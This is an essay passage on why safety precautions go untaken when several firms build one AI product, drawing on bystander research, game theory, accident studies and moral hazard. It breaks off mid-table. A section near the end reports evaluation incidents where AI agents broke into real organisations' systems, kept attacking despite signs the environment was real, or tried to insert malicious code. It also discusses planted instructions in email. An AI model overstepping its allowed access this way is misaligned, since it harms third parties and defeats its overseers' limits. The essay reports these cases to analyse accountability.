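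A missing approval step is more like the case of the small man. It doesn't look dangerous, no attacker is in sight, and acting takes time and perhaps an awkward conversation. The provider's engineers and the connector's volunteers are also present only virtually, as names on a website. One would therefore expect more diffusion between firms than within a team whose members know each other.

Studies of real street violence give a more hopeful picture of crowds. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues examined security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them. Each additional bystander raised the odds of help by 10%, which would lift a 90.9% chance to about 91.7%.

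These results are compatible with the seizure experiment. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened, so most people did nothing even though the victim got help. Help was also defined broadly enough to include calming gestures, and friends of the people fighting counted as bystanders. Most importantly, everyone on the street could see the fight and whether anybody had stepped in, while a gap between two firms' products is much less visible.

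Sometimes bystanders do act and the harm happens anyway. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* (Levine, Walton and colleagues, 2025) counted 205 verbal interventions by bystanders in under 12 minutes, 177 of them directed at the police. The officers, who had the power to stop, mostly ignored them. Diffusion of responsibility does not explain this kind of failure, and naming an owner would not fix it unless the owner had the authority to stop the harm.

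Email requests for help are closer to office life than seizures or street fights are. In *Prosocial priming and bystander effect in an online context* (2022), Scaffidi Abbate, Misuraca and colleagues sent students in Palermo an email from an invented former classmate who needed lecture slides. When the student was the only recipient, 18 of 50 sent the slides, compared with 5 of 40 when the address line listed 14 other people. In an earlier study they describe, 400 students received a similar request and were also less likely to reply if they could see that others had received it.

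The drop disappeared when the sender mentioned that her thesis was about altruism and added a picture on that theme. Of the sole recipients, 16 of 41 helped, as did 19 of the 44 who saw other names. This is weak evidence that a reminder would work as well as assigning an owner, because the study was small, psychologists dispute how well such cues work outside the laboratory, and the researchers could not tell who had read the email.

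If all 15 recipients had been real and each had a 5 in 40 chance of helping, the sender would have had an 87% chance of getting at least one reply with slides, compared with 36% from writing to one person. Addressing a request to a single person makes that person more likely to respond but removes 14 other chances of a reply, so the bystander effect alone does not justify naming an owner.

### The volunteer's dilemma

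Game theory offers a better argument. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) described a game in which a group needs only one volunteer, and connected it to the diffusion of responsibility that Darley and Latané had studied. Each of N players decides whether to volunteer, at a cost c, without knowing what the others will do. If at least one volunteers, everyone receives a benefit b, which is larger than c; otherwise nobody receives anything. Each player would rather volunteer than have nobody do it, but would prefer somebody else to volunteer.

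Suppose all the players are alike and each volunteers with probability p. A player who volunteers gets b − c for certain. A player who doesn't gets b only if at least one of the other N − 1 volunteers, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^(N−1). In equilibrium the two options must be equally good, because otherwise everyone would choose the better one:

b − c = b × [1 − (1 − p)^(N−1)]

This simplifies to (1 − p)^(N−1) = c/b, so each player stays out with probability (c/b)^(1/(N−1)). The probability that all N stay out is the Nth power of that, or (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

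Suppose that in the clinic's case a leak would cost each party $50,000 in lost business and reputation, and that each precaution costs $10,000. Then c/b is 0.2.

| Parties who could prevent the leak | Chance that each acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 4 | 42% | 12% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

The tool builder, the integrator and the clinic could each have stopped the leak alone, and the chance that none of them acts is 9%. That chance would rise to 12% if the model provider could also block suspicious messages, and it approaches 20% as more parties are added. The risk grows because each new party makes the others less likely to act, which slightly outweighs the help it provides.

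The game also has equilibria in which exactly one player volunteers and the rest rely on that player. There is one for each player, and the players don't know which of them should volunteer. Naming an owner settles this. Once the integrator knows that the others will do nothing, it gains $40,000 by adding the click, so it has a reason to add it even if nobody checks. The integrator is no worse off for being chosen, because each player's expected gain in the game without an owner is also $40,000. The other parties now gain the full $50,000.

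Having an owner also prevents duplicated work. Without one, two or more of the three parties would pay for a precaution 58% of the time. The extra spending is wasted in the game, though a security engineer might welcome a second barrier in a real system.

The owner's incentive to act depends on the others knowing who the owner is. In a study reported in The Psychologist, Kyle Thomas, Steven Pinker and colleagues had more than 2,000 online participants play a similar game in groups of two or five. Players responded both to whether others were present and to what they thought the others knew. If the integrator's manager names an owner in a private message, staff at the clinic may still assume that the job is unassigned, or the owner may suspect that someone at the clinic is already doing it.

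The argument fails if the benefit to a party is smaller than the cost. If only the patients suffer from a leak, the integrator has no selfish reason to spend $10,000, even if it is the named owner.

### What people do in the game

People volunteer more than the theory predicts, especially in large groups. *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) tested groups of two to 12 people and found that individuals volunteered less often as groups grew, as the equilibrium implies. But according to Kopányi-Peuker's summary of the experiment, larger groups were more likely to have at least one volunteer, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

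Kopányi-Peuker ran the game once with 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia. The benefit was 10 euros, and volunteering cost either 5 or 8. In groups of three, 31% volunteered at the lower cost and 20% at the higher. The rate did not keep falling in larger groups, and about a fifth of the people in groups of around 100 volunteered. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, although only one group of 39 and one of about 100 played at each cost.

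Groups of three did much worse, with a volunteer in only 67% of them at the lower cost and 41% at the higher. They earned 61% and 34% of what they would have earned with exactly one volunteer each, while groups of 15 earned over 90%. This matters for composite AI systems because often only a few parties can take a particular precaution. Although the theory is wrong about large groups, groups as small as the clinic's three parties often fail to produce a volunteer in practice, and choosing one in advance would help them most.

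Letting people wait and see does not fully solve the problem. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes for one member to make an investment that would benefit them all. Someone invested in about 84% of the groups, but in roughly two-thirds of those, only in the last moments. A software team with a fixed release date might behave similarly, leaving the person who finally adds the approval step little time to test it.

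### When one bad choice is enough

In the volunteer's dilemma, one party's good choice is enough to protect everyone, but some safeguards work only if every party acts. Suppose all four parties keep copies of the clinic's emails for troubleshooting. The test results stay private only if every party encrypts its copy. An engineer who expects another firm to be careless may see little point in encrypting her own firm's copy.

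In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) studied choices of this kind. A person is pivotal if their choice decides the outcome. Falk and Szech (2017) describe the experiments in detail in an earlier working paper with the same title. In the first experiment, 252 people in Bonn could take 10 euros and have a healthy mouse killed, or take nothing and let it live. Some decided alone about one mouse, and others decided in groups of eight, where all eight mice died if anyone took the money. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have died, but participants learned this only afterwards.

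In an experiment where taking money led to the death of mice, 46.0% of participants took the money when deciding alone and 58.6% did in groups. All the mice in every group died. People who thought their choice mattered were less likely to take the money. Of the 17 group members who expected nobody else to take it, only one did.

A second experiment, with 481 people, replaced the mouse with a donation of 15 euros to a charity for children with cancer. When people decided alone, 39.7% made the selfish choice of keeping 10 euros instead. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled the whole group's donation, 58.3% chose selfishly when everyone decided at once and 72.1% when they decided in turn. The difference between the two group versions could be due to chance, but selfish choices were clearly more common in both than among people deciding alone. When members chose in turn, almost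 nobody gave up the money after learning that an earlier member had taken it. When the groups played again, selfish choices rose by 12 to 14 percentage points, presumably because people had learned that their own restraint was unlikely to save the donation.

People might have claimed to be powerless as an excuse for taking the money. To check this, Falk and Szech asked 87 outsiders to predict what the groups would do. The outsiders' predictions were much like the participants' own.

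Participants who chose in turn were like firms in a supply chain, each of which sees some of what happened upstream and must guess what will happen downstream. An integrator that discovers the connector stores emails unencrypted may decide that encrypting its own copy is pointless. Falk and Szech advise organisations to give responsibility to individuals and to avoid arrangements in which the worst member of a group can determine the outcome. Each copy of the clinic's emails needs its own owner, because one owner for the whole system would be enough only if that person could inspect all four firms.

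Not everyone reasons this way. About 18% of participants who believed their choice could not matter still turned down money offered for killing mice. Some engineers will encrypt the emails regardless of what they expect other firms to do.

### Strangers and paid engineers

In some ways the parties behind the clinic's assistant resemble the students on the intercom. The integrator's engineer can't see what the provider is doing about planted instructions, or whether the clinic has restricted its folders. Darley and Latané compared the students to witnesses in separate apartments, who couldn't talk through the walls and so perhaps couldn't overcome the diffusion of responsibility.

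But the engineer, unlike the students, can write to the clinic and ask. She has weeks rather than seconds to act, and often a job description that settles who is responsible for a task. Willingness to help may also not be enough, because adding an approval step requires skill and access to the code, whereas any student could walk down the corridor and report the seizure.

Two studies come closer to paid work, and their results differ. In *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) hired more than 2,000 people through an online labour market to rate internet comments for hate speech. After the first batch, they asked for a volunteer to rate 30 more. Everyone on a team received a 90-cent bonus if at least one member did so. Between 51% and 55% of workers volunteered whether their team had three, 30 or 300 members, even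 though about 93% could recall its size.

When the bonus depended only on the worker's own choice, 68.4% did the extra batch. Workers volunteered less when someone else could do the job, but the number of others made no difference. Those who expected a colleague to volunteer were more likely to volunteer themselves, which is the opposite of waiting for others. Team size did matter when the researchers told another set of workers that the extra ratings had no importance beyond the bonus. Perhaps engineers who think a safeguard is worthwhile are less inclined to leave it to others than those who see it as paperwork. That would fit the low status of ethics forms among the engineers Widder and Nafus met.

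The other study, *The voice bystander effect* (Hussain, Shu and colleagues, 2019), found that employees were less willing to tell their managers about a problem when they thought many colleagues knew about it. Maryland Smith Research (2019), a business school's news service, reports that the researchers surveyed 132 employees and their managers at a large electronics company, then ran experiments with 163 students and 440 working adults. The pattern remained after the researchers allowed for whether people felt safe speaking up and whether they thought it would help.

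Hussain and colleagues expected the effect mainly where an employee's coworkers had good relationships with their managers, since the employee could then reasonably assume that one of them had already mentioned the problem. A friendly, well-run software team might therefore be more prone to this kind of silence than a dysfunctional one. However, the company survey shows only a correlation, and the working adults responded to a written scenario rather than a real problem.

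Feeling part of the same group can also make people more likely to help. In a British experiment that Barleben and O'Mahony describe, Manchester United supporters saw a jogger fall and were more likely to help if he wore their team's shirt than if he wore Liverpool's. When the researchers first prompted them to think of themselves as football fans in general, they helped the Liverpool supporter just as readily. Engineers who think of the clinic's assistant as a shared product may take more interest in its gaps than those who think only of their own component.

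Neither workplace study gives a simple reason to prefer one person to a group. If 51% of workers volunteer, a team of three has about an 88% chance of getting at least one volunteer, which is higher than the 68.4% of workers who did the task when only their own bonus was at stake. To do better than the team, a named owner has to be considerably more reliable than someone who is just working alone.

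There is some evidence that a promise can make people more reliable. In *Crime, Commitment, and the Responsive Bystander*, Moriarty (1975) staged thefts of a portable radio from a beach blanket in New York. People who had agreed to watch the owner's belongings were more likely to notice the theft and, if they noticed it, more likely to stop the thief. A promise also made people more likely to intervene in a similar experiment with a suitcase in a cafeteria. In a preliminary test reported in *Sex Differences in Bystander Intervention in a Theft*, Austin (1979) found that no one intervened without an earlier verbal commitment.

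The people on the beach didn't know each other, but one short request was enough to change what they did. It also made them pay attention, which matters for a flaw that nobody will notice without looking. But they had agreed in person to an easy task that lasted a few minutes. An engineer may learn from a spreadsheet that she owns the mail connector, along with 40 other components. Trials in which firms assign work to their own engineers are therefore a better test of whether naming an owner helps.

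## The view that no team sees the whole system

A named owner can act only on a danger she knows about. In the clinic's case, each party could test its own part (the provider the model, the volunteers the connector, the integrator the application, and the clinic its settings), and every part could pass. The leak appears only when the parts work together, which none of these tests covers.

More diligence in testing individual parts would not help much, because those tests cover none of the combinations. Four parts form 11 combinations of two or more, and ten parts form 1,013. Most combinations are harmless, but an engineer can't tell which without knowing how the neighbouring parts behave, and programmers adopted modular design partly to avoid needing that knowledge. If this is why teams fail to take precautions, firms should change what information teams share and what each part allows its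 neighbours to do. Much of the case for this remedy comes from accidents in older industries.

### Explanations from accident research

In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), the British sociologist Barry Turner studied official reports on 84 accidents and argued that disasters typically build up over years, while the warnings are scattered among people who never put them together. In 1968, for example, a train hit a road transporter at an automatic crossing in Hixon, Staffordshire, and 11 people died. Seeing the danger required combining two facts. The railway knew that a train would arrive about 24 seconds after the warning began, and the haulier could have worked out that its 120-ton transformer would take about a minute to cross.

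The American sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that people could always work out what was happening in time. *Normal Accidents* (1984) describes systems whose parts interact in ways nobody expects, and where events follow one another too quickly for anyone to intervene. Perrow argued that small failures in such systems will sometimes combine disastrously whatever the managers do, and that extra safety devices add more parts that can interact. His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators thought the valve was shut and cut back the emergency cooling water.

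However, the presidential commission on the accident found that a similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer had urged the company to warn operators, but no warning reached Three Mile Island. This fits Turner's account better than Perrow's.

The psychologist James Reason offered a more practical approach in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). He distinguished mistakes made by people on the spot from latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers and managers create long before an accident and that do no harm until something else goes wrong. Each defence is like a slice of Swiss cheese, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Engineers can start closing the holes without predicting how they will line up. For example, they can add the missing approval step at the clinic without knowing what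 the attacker's email will contain.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) complicates the idea that people simply lack information. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped past a rubber seal in a booster rocket. Engineers had first seen damage to such a seal in 1981. Each time a shuttle came back safely despite damage, they became more confident that the damage was acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She also described structural secrecy, in which specialisation and the summarising of reports for busy managers hide problems without anyone intending it. Circulating more data about the seals would have reduced the secrecy, but it would not have changed the belief that damaged seals were normal.

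The engineer Nancy Leveson objects to explaining accidents as combinations of failures, because an accident can happen when no component has failed. In *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, Leveson, Allen and Storey treat safety as a control problem. The analyst states a constraint, such as "no patient data leaves without approval", then asks at each level of the organisation who was supposed to enforce it, how they understood the situation, and what feedback would have corrected that understanding.

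These researchers mostly started with accidents and traced their causes. Organisations that never have an accident may also have scattered warnings and tolerated faults, so the theories are more useful for deciding where to look than for predicting which systems will fail.

### Two helicopters over Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The fighters were patrolling a no-fly zone that protected Kurdish refugees. The weather was clear, and both flights were under the control of an AWACS, a radar plane whose crew directs other aircraft. According to an official familiar with the inquiries, investigators identified more than 130 mistakes. Yet Leveson and colleagues found that all the equipment worked as intended, except perhaps the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft.

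In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, an army officer and organisational researcher, explained the accident as a result of "practical drift", the gradual separation of practice from written procedure. Each unit adapts the rules to suit its own work, which does little harm while the units seldom depend on each other. The drift becomes dangerous when they suddenly do, because each unit expects the others to be following the written rules.

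A written rule barred allied aircraft from entering the zone before fighters had checked it. The helicopters visited Zakhu, a town just inside the zone, so often that they had an official exception, but nobody told the fighter pilots. On the day of the accident the helicopters entered first, checked in with the AWACS and landed at Zakhu. Half an hour later they reported leaving for Irbil, deep inside the zone. Around the time the F-15s arrived, mountains hid the helicopters from radar, and the letter H that marked them disappeared from the AWACS screens.

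The lead F-15 pilot detected a slow, low-flying aircraft and queried it electronically. The helicopters were transmitting the code for flights outside the zone because their crews did not know that a different one applied inside. The pilot reported the contact to the AWACS twice. The crew first answered that they saw nothing there, then that they had a radar return, but they did not mention friendly helicopters. The pilot flew past to look, mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi Hinds and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman replied "tally two", meaning he saw two helicopters. The lead pilot took this as confirmation, and both pilots fired.

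| Who | What they knew | What they didn't know or wrongly assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Helicopter crews | They had permission to enter before the fighters | That the zone had its own identification code and radio frequency |
| F-15 pilots | Nobody was supposed to enter before them | That friendly helicopters were in the zone; almost everyone had told them there were none |
| AWACS controller for flights to and from the zone | The helicopters had left Zakhu for a place code-named LIMA | He thought they would stay near the border, and did not look up the name |
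| AWACS controller for the zone | The fighters had arrived | That the helicopters were in the zone |
| Senior officer on the AWACS | The rules required pilots to consult him about a possible enemy | He expected the F-15 pilots to ask before firing |
| Task force commander | F-16 pilots received the helicopters' schedules | He assumed the F-15 pilots did too |

The radios are an example of a precaution that made sense within one unit but failed when that unit had to work with another. The F-15s had new anti-jamming radios and the helicopters did not, so the helicopters stayed on the frequency for flights outside the zone. Staff had described this to the commander as a safety measure. F-15 pilots had orders to switch off the anti-jamming feature when talking to several types of aircraft that lacked it, but the orders did not list Black Hawks. Six months before the accident, helicopter pilots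 had complained that fighters kept locking radar onto them and that they urgently needed a way to talk to the fighters. The helicopter pilots got new radios only after the accident.

Drift is clearest in how the AWACS crew handled the helicopters. Controllers were supposed to hand each aircraft over to a second controller when it entered the zone. Crews had stopped doing this for helicopters, probably because helicopters usually stayed near the border and a short visit would have required two handovers. Snook attributes the missing handover to a broken computer terminal, which interfered with communication between the two controllers. Leveson and colleagues reply that crews normally skipped the handover even when the two controllers sat side by side. If so, repairing the terminal would have achieved little. They think commanders should have written a procedure for helicopters and checked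 whether local habits were still safe.

The AWACS crew as a group knew about both flights, so ignorance alone does not explain the accident. The surveillance staff said their responsibility ended at the zone's southern edge, while the other controllers thought surveillance tracked unknown aircraft everywhere. One officer put an arrow on a colleague's screen to ask about a helicopter symbol that had separated from its track. The colleague did not respond, and the arrow vanished after 60 seconds. Two experienced officers were on board to guide the new crew, but one was on a break and the other was napping. Snook attributed the crew's inaction partly to diffuse responsibility, citing Darley and Latané. Even this classic example of the system view seems to include people who left a task to each other. The participants' explanations call for some caution, though, because several faced prosecution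 and the pilots changed their accounts within a week.

Better information would have been easy to provide. The head of the F-16 squadron had already made a special effort to get the helicopter schedules, since his pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet the helicopters. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review for Congress, reports that the military added the helicopters' flight times to the daily orders after the accident. This was one of hundreds of changes, so nobody can tell how much it contributed on its own. Someone also has to be responsible for passing information on, and the operation lost the post that handled communication between the Army and Air Force headquarters when its structure changed in 1991. Nothing replaced that post.

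### An assumption about 737 MAX pilots

Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, false readings from one sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise such a malfunction and correct it within about four seconds. That assumption passed through several groups, and each had a reason not to question it.

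The design team added MCAS, software that adjusted the tail, to compensate for the effect of the MAX's larger engines on the plane's handling. It originally acted only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, and only when two different kinds of measurement both indicated a need for it. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, dropped one of the two measurements and allowed it to move the tail about four times as far, so one faulty sensor could now trigger a much stronger response.

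Boeing's safety analysts relied on the four seconds when they rated the danger of an unintended activation. Because they expected pilots to correct it quickly, they did not class it as catastrophic in ordinary flight, and the lower rating allowed the design to depend on one sensor. America's National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the tail, but had not simulated the sensor failure that would make it move. A real failure also shook the control column and set off warnings about speed and altitude. The pilots on the accident flights had to interpret all these signals at once.

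A supplier, now called Collins Aerospace, wrote the software to Boeing's specification, which it could do correctly without considering how fast pilots react. The pilots could not correct the assumption either, because Boeing had persuaded the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave MCAS out of their manual. The FAA's training specialists agreed to this while still believing that the software acted only at high speed.

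The FAA had also delegated much of the safety approval to Boeing employees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), an international panel of regulators, found that the certification documents did not evaluate MCAS as a complete and integrated function. Its description was spread across many documents, so a careful official could have checked one of them and missed the danger. The airline's own staff also failed to pass on information. The day before the Indonesian crash, another crew had the same malfunction on the same aircraft and landed safely by switching off the automatic tail control. Their written report did not mention that they had switched it off.

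Much of this case supports the system view, but some evidence suggests that people withheld information deliberately. A committee of the US House of Representatives (2020) found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the malfunction in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Some employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this, and the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Better channels between organisations don't help much when people who have the information decide not to share it. Boeing had a commercial motive, since it had promised airlines that their pilots would not need costly simulator training.

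### What changes when models are joined

Aircraft engineers can take a sensor out and test it. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary modular parts to Lego bricks, which keep their shape when connected, and AI components to the ingredients of a blended soup. If a firm adapts one supplier's model using data bought from another, nobody can easily tell from the finished model which supplier caused a given fault.

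Suppliers may also be connected in ways that the customer can't see. Suppose the purchased dataset includes material that the provider had already used to train the model. The adapted model may then be overconfident about cases that appear in both sets of training data, and the firm has no reason to look for this. A firm usually knows its direct suppliers and perhaps some of theirs. Hopkins and colleagues define hidden interactions as those beyond this horizon, and expect more of them in longer chains.

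A more familiar problem is that a model update can break software built on the model. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same programming problems to two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. They found that 52% of the March 2023 version's answers ran as submitted, but only 10% of the June version's did, largely because the newer version added formatting marks around the code. Someone reading the answer on a screen would hardly have noticed the marks, but a program that fed the answer directly into another tool would have broken. Many providers now let customers stay on a dated version of a model, which gives integrators time to test the next one, but they must still switch when the provider retires the old one.

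Sometimes the integrator can't repair the damage from an upstream change. Hopkins and colleagues describe control as dispersed when no downstream change can restore what the upstream change took away. The integrator's only remaining option may be to find another supplier.

Even honest information can degrade as it passes from firm to firm. Suppose an employer must explain why its hiring software rejected an applicant. The software uses one company's model to judge CVs, and that model uses another company's text-extraction tool. Each company estimates how much its own output changes when its input changes slightly. The employer combines these estimates by multiplying them along the chain, as the chain rule in calculus requires. Every estimate contains some error, and the later steps can magnify the errors of the earlier ones. For a chain of d models, Hopkins and colleagues show that the expected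 squared error of the final explanation can reach

C^(d−1) × (the error of the first explanation) + K × (1 + C + … + C^(d−2))

where C and K are constants that depend on the models and on how noisy the estimates are. If C were 2, a chain of four models could multiply the first error by eight and add another seven times K.

They also simulated chains of small neural networks. As the chains became longer or wider, the combined explanations agreed less with explanations computed with access to every model. An applicant who followed the combined explanation would have had to change more to reverse the decision. The networks were simple and the data artificial, so the size of the effect may differ in real products. The employer could avoid the problem by querying the upstream models directly, but a single explanation may take hundreds or thousands of queries, which could be very expensive.

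Upstream choices can limit a customer even when it seems free to change them. Imagine that a provider trains a model whose scores barely depend on an applicant's sex. A customer adapts it and wants scores that barely depend on age. Hopkins and colleagues derive a relationship of this form:

(ε_v / ε_p) × A ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ η_v × B

Here ε_p and ε_v measure how much the scores depend on sex in the provider's model and in the adapted one, η_v measures how much the adapted model's scores depend on age, and ‖r‖ is the overall size of the weights the customer trains. A and B depend on other features of the models. The customer can undo the provider's choice by letting ε_v rise, but this requires larger weights, while keeping η_v low requires smaller ones. The customer may therefore have to give up accuracy or part of its own aim. Fairness is only an example, and the provider's choice may be a good one.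 But a customer who learns only that the base model is fair has no warning of the trade-off.

These results make the system view more plausible for AI than the analogy with aircraft does alone. They also suggest that passing more documents down the chain will not be enough. Somebody has to test the assembled product and retest it when a part changes.

### Two sets of tests that reached the internet

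A series of failed safety tests in 2026 closely fits the system view. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to break into fictional companies' computers. Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access. But Irregular, an outside firm, had built the environment, and because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it was connected to the internet without either of them knowing. In three incidents, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. One fictional target happened to share its name with a real company's website.

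Someone who saw only the prompt or only the environment could have found it acceptable. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reports that tests for two other customers, OpenAI and Meta, also reached real systems, and that Irregular attributed all three companies' cases to "the exact same evaluation-environment issue".

Anthropic's remedies were mostly changes at the boundary. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic had relied largely on the environment's configuration as its only layer of defence. It now asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment is isolated, and to monitor the model in real time. Prompts should also give limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, since an instruction still applies if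 the claim is false. These precautions are sensible, but Anthropic has not reported how well they work together in practice.

The misunderstanding was only part of the explanation. In a later assessment that included a fourth incident, Anthropic withdrew its earlier judgement that the failures were mainly operational. The researchers replayed parts of the most worrying run, by a model called Claude Mythos 5, with clearer evidence that the environment was real. The model kept attacking until that evidence was unambiguous. The open connection made the harm possible, but a better-behaved model might have stopped.

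Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different kind of incident in July 2026. During its own cybersecurity tests, AI agents targeted real people and tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) makes it fairly clear who controlled what. AISI gave the agents internet access, which the accompanying technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), describes as "a deliberate part of AISI's evaluation configuration". It also switched off the model providers' filters against cyberattacks, which it could do as a trusted tester. When its security team noticed unusual traffic, AISI stopped every run within an hour.

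One organisation therefore held all three controls, and the published accounts show neither diffusion of responsibility nor a gap between two teams' knowledge like the one between Anthropic and Irregular. AISI had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. This is more like the shuttle engineers' growing confidence in damaged seals. People inside AISI may each have expected a colleague to reopen the question, but nothing AISI has published shows this.

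### Whether the system becomes an excuse

If an accident has 130 causes, it can seem that nobody is to blame. The aftermath of the helicopter shootdown lends this worry some support. Of the 14 officers the military investigated, one was court-martialed and acquitted, one received a reprimand as formal punishment without a trial, nine received administrative letters, and three faced no adverse action.

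Describing the system may even have obscured what individuals did. The Air Force's accident board concentrated on command and control. GAO found that the board's report did not discuss the F-15 pilots' duty to tell the senior officer on the AWACS about an unidentified aircraft, and that it repeated an inaccurate claim that this officer had no authority to stop the attack. About a week before the attack, F-15 pilots had initially ignored an instruction from an officer in the same role to break off an interception, and the director of operations had responded by reminding pilots of the duty to report. GAO thought including such facts might have raised questions useful to those deciding on discipline.

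But the board left out part of the system. An analyst who follows Leveson's method has to ask what each person was supposed to control, what they knew and why they acted as they did. The helicopter crews used the wrong code because they didn't know the right one, while the wingman knew that he had not identified the helicopters, said nothing about it and fired. Porter and colleagues tie blame to choice and foresight, and by those criteria the wingman is much more to blame than the crews.

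The same analysis can shift responsibility up the chain of command. Whoever allowed the helicopters to enter early could have told the fighter squadrons. The commander could have asked whether the F-15 pilots received the same schedules as the F-16 pilots. Neither step required anyone to foresee this particular accident, because coordinating the Army and the Air Force was part of the commanders' job. Investigators who stopped at the pilot who fired would have missed both opportunities.

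Organisations can also accept responsibility for a boundary before anyone has decided who was at fault. After the misunderstanding with Irregular, Anthropic committed to approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is the company's own account of its conduct, but if the organisations on both sides of a boundary did the same, neither could leave the checking to the other.

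A gap between parts also does not excuse someone who knows about it. If a manager at the integrator knew that nobody had tested the model, connector and mailbox together, and released the assistant anyway to save two weeks, he understood the gap well enough to close it.

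## The view that leaving risk to others pays

The integrator's managers may know what the email assistant can do and that preventing a leak is their job, and still release it without an approval step. Customers dislike extra clicks, and most of the harm from a leak would fall on patients and other firms. If this is the usual reason for inaction, each party declines responsibility because accepting it would leave them worse off, not because they are confused or waiting for someone else to act. The remedy would then be to change who bears the harm, since naming an owner or sharing more information would change little.

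Refusing to take on a risk saves a firm the cost of the precaution and can also make the firm harder to hold liable. If the integrator promised in its documentation to screen outgoing mail, a patient's lawyer could quote the promise. If its engineers studied planted instructions and wrote up what they found, the firm could no longer claim that the leak was unforeseeable. A firm that looked into the risk might therefore fare worse in court than one that didn't.

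Boeing promised to spare airlines simulator training, and one of Widder and Nafus's interviewees feared that talk of ethics would drive customers away. Both anecdotes fit this account, but the better reason to take it seriously is that it doesn't require anybody to be unusually greedy.

### Why sharing a loss weakens the motive to prevent it

Suppose the approval step costs the integrator $20,000 and reduces the chance of a $1 million leak from 6% to 1%. The step saves 5% of $1 million, or $50,000, on average, so it is well worth building. But if the four parties would split the loss equally, the integrator pays the whole $20,000 and saves only a quarter of the $50,000, which is $12,500. It does better by leaving the step out. The other three parties would have saved $37,500 between them without paying anything.

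Moral hazard is economists' term for the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears part of the cost. Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) analysed the case where this affects every member of a group at once. Border's notes of the same title (2004) explain the reasoning step by step and fill gaps in Holmstrom's proof.

Each of n members chooses an amount of effort, a_i, at a private cost v_i(a_i). Everyone can see the team's total result, x, but nobody can see what any one member did, so a member's pay can depend only on x. Member i receives s_i(x), and the payments to all members add up to x. Effort is efficient when a little more of it from member i would add exactly as much to the result as it costs that member:

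∂x/∂a_i = v_i′(a_i)

But members compare the cost with their own share of the gain, so they stop where

s_i′(x) × ∂x/∂a_i = v_i′(a_i)

Both equations can hold only if s_i′(x) = 1, meaning member i keeps all of any extra dollar the team earns. Two or more people cannot each keep all of the same dollar, so no way of dividing the full result gives everyone the right incentive.

Border points out that this proof covers only smooth sharing rules, and gives a second proof for the rest. Because nobody knows who slacked, a rule that deters everyone must cut everyone's pay whenever the result falls. With four members, total pay would have to fall by about four times as much as the result did. But a team that always pays out exactly what it earns can reduce total pay only by the amount it lost.

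The same limit applies in the clinic example. A party gains from spending $20,000 to save $50,000 only if it bears more than 40% of the loss, and at most two parties can each bear that much. If the tool builder, the integrator and the clinic each had a separate precaution on these terms, at least one of them would not gain from taking it, however the $1 million loss was divided.

The solution is to make the payments add up to more than the loss. If each of the four parties had to pay the full $1 million after a leak, each would save $50,000 by taking its own $20,000 precaution. Patients would get $1 million, and the other $3 million would have to go to someone outside the group, such as the state. Holmstrom thought this required a principal, someone above the team who can run a scheme that doesn't balance its budget. He thought this gave firms with a separate owner an advantage over partnerships.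 The companies behind the clinic's assistant are more like a partnership, since nobody owns all four.

Rasmusen (1987) found in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* that this remedy does not generally work when members dislike risk. A small software firm might leave the market rather than face a $1 million bill for someone else's carelessness. Rasmusen also describes a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member when the result is poor. It can produce efficient effort in more cases than any other scheme that balances the budget, but a court seems unlikely to adopt it.

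### What a duty or full liability changes

Holmstrom's problem arises because nobody can see who did what. In software, investigators often can, since the code shows whether the application had an approval step. A legislature or court can then make the integrator pay for its own omission. The integrator's expected costs under four rules, including the $20,000 for the step if it builds one, are:

| Rule | Without the step | With the step | Does it build the step? |
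|---|---|---|---|
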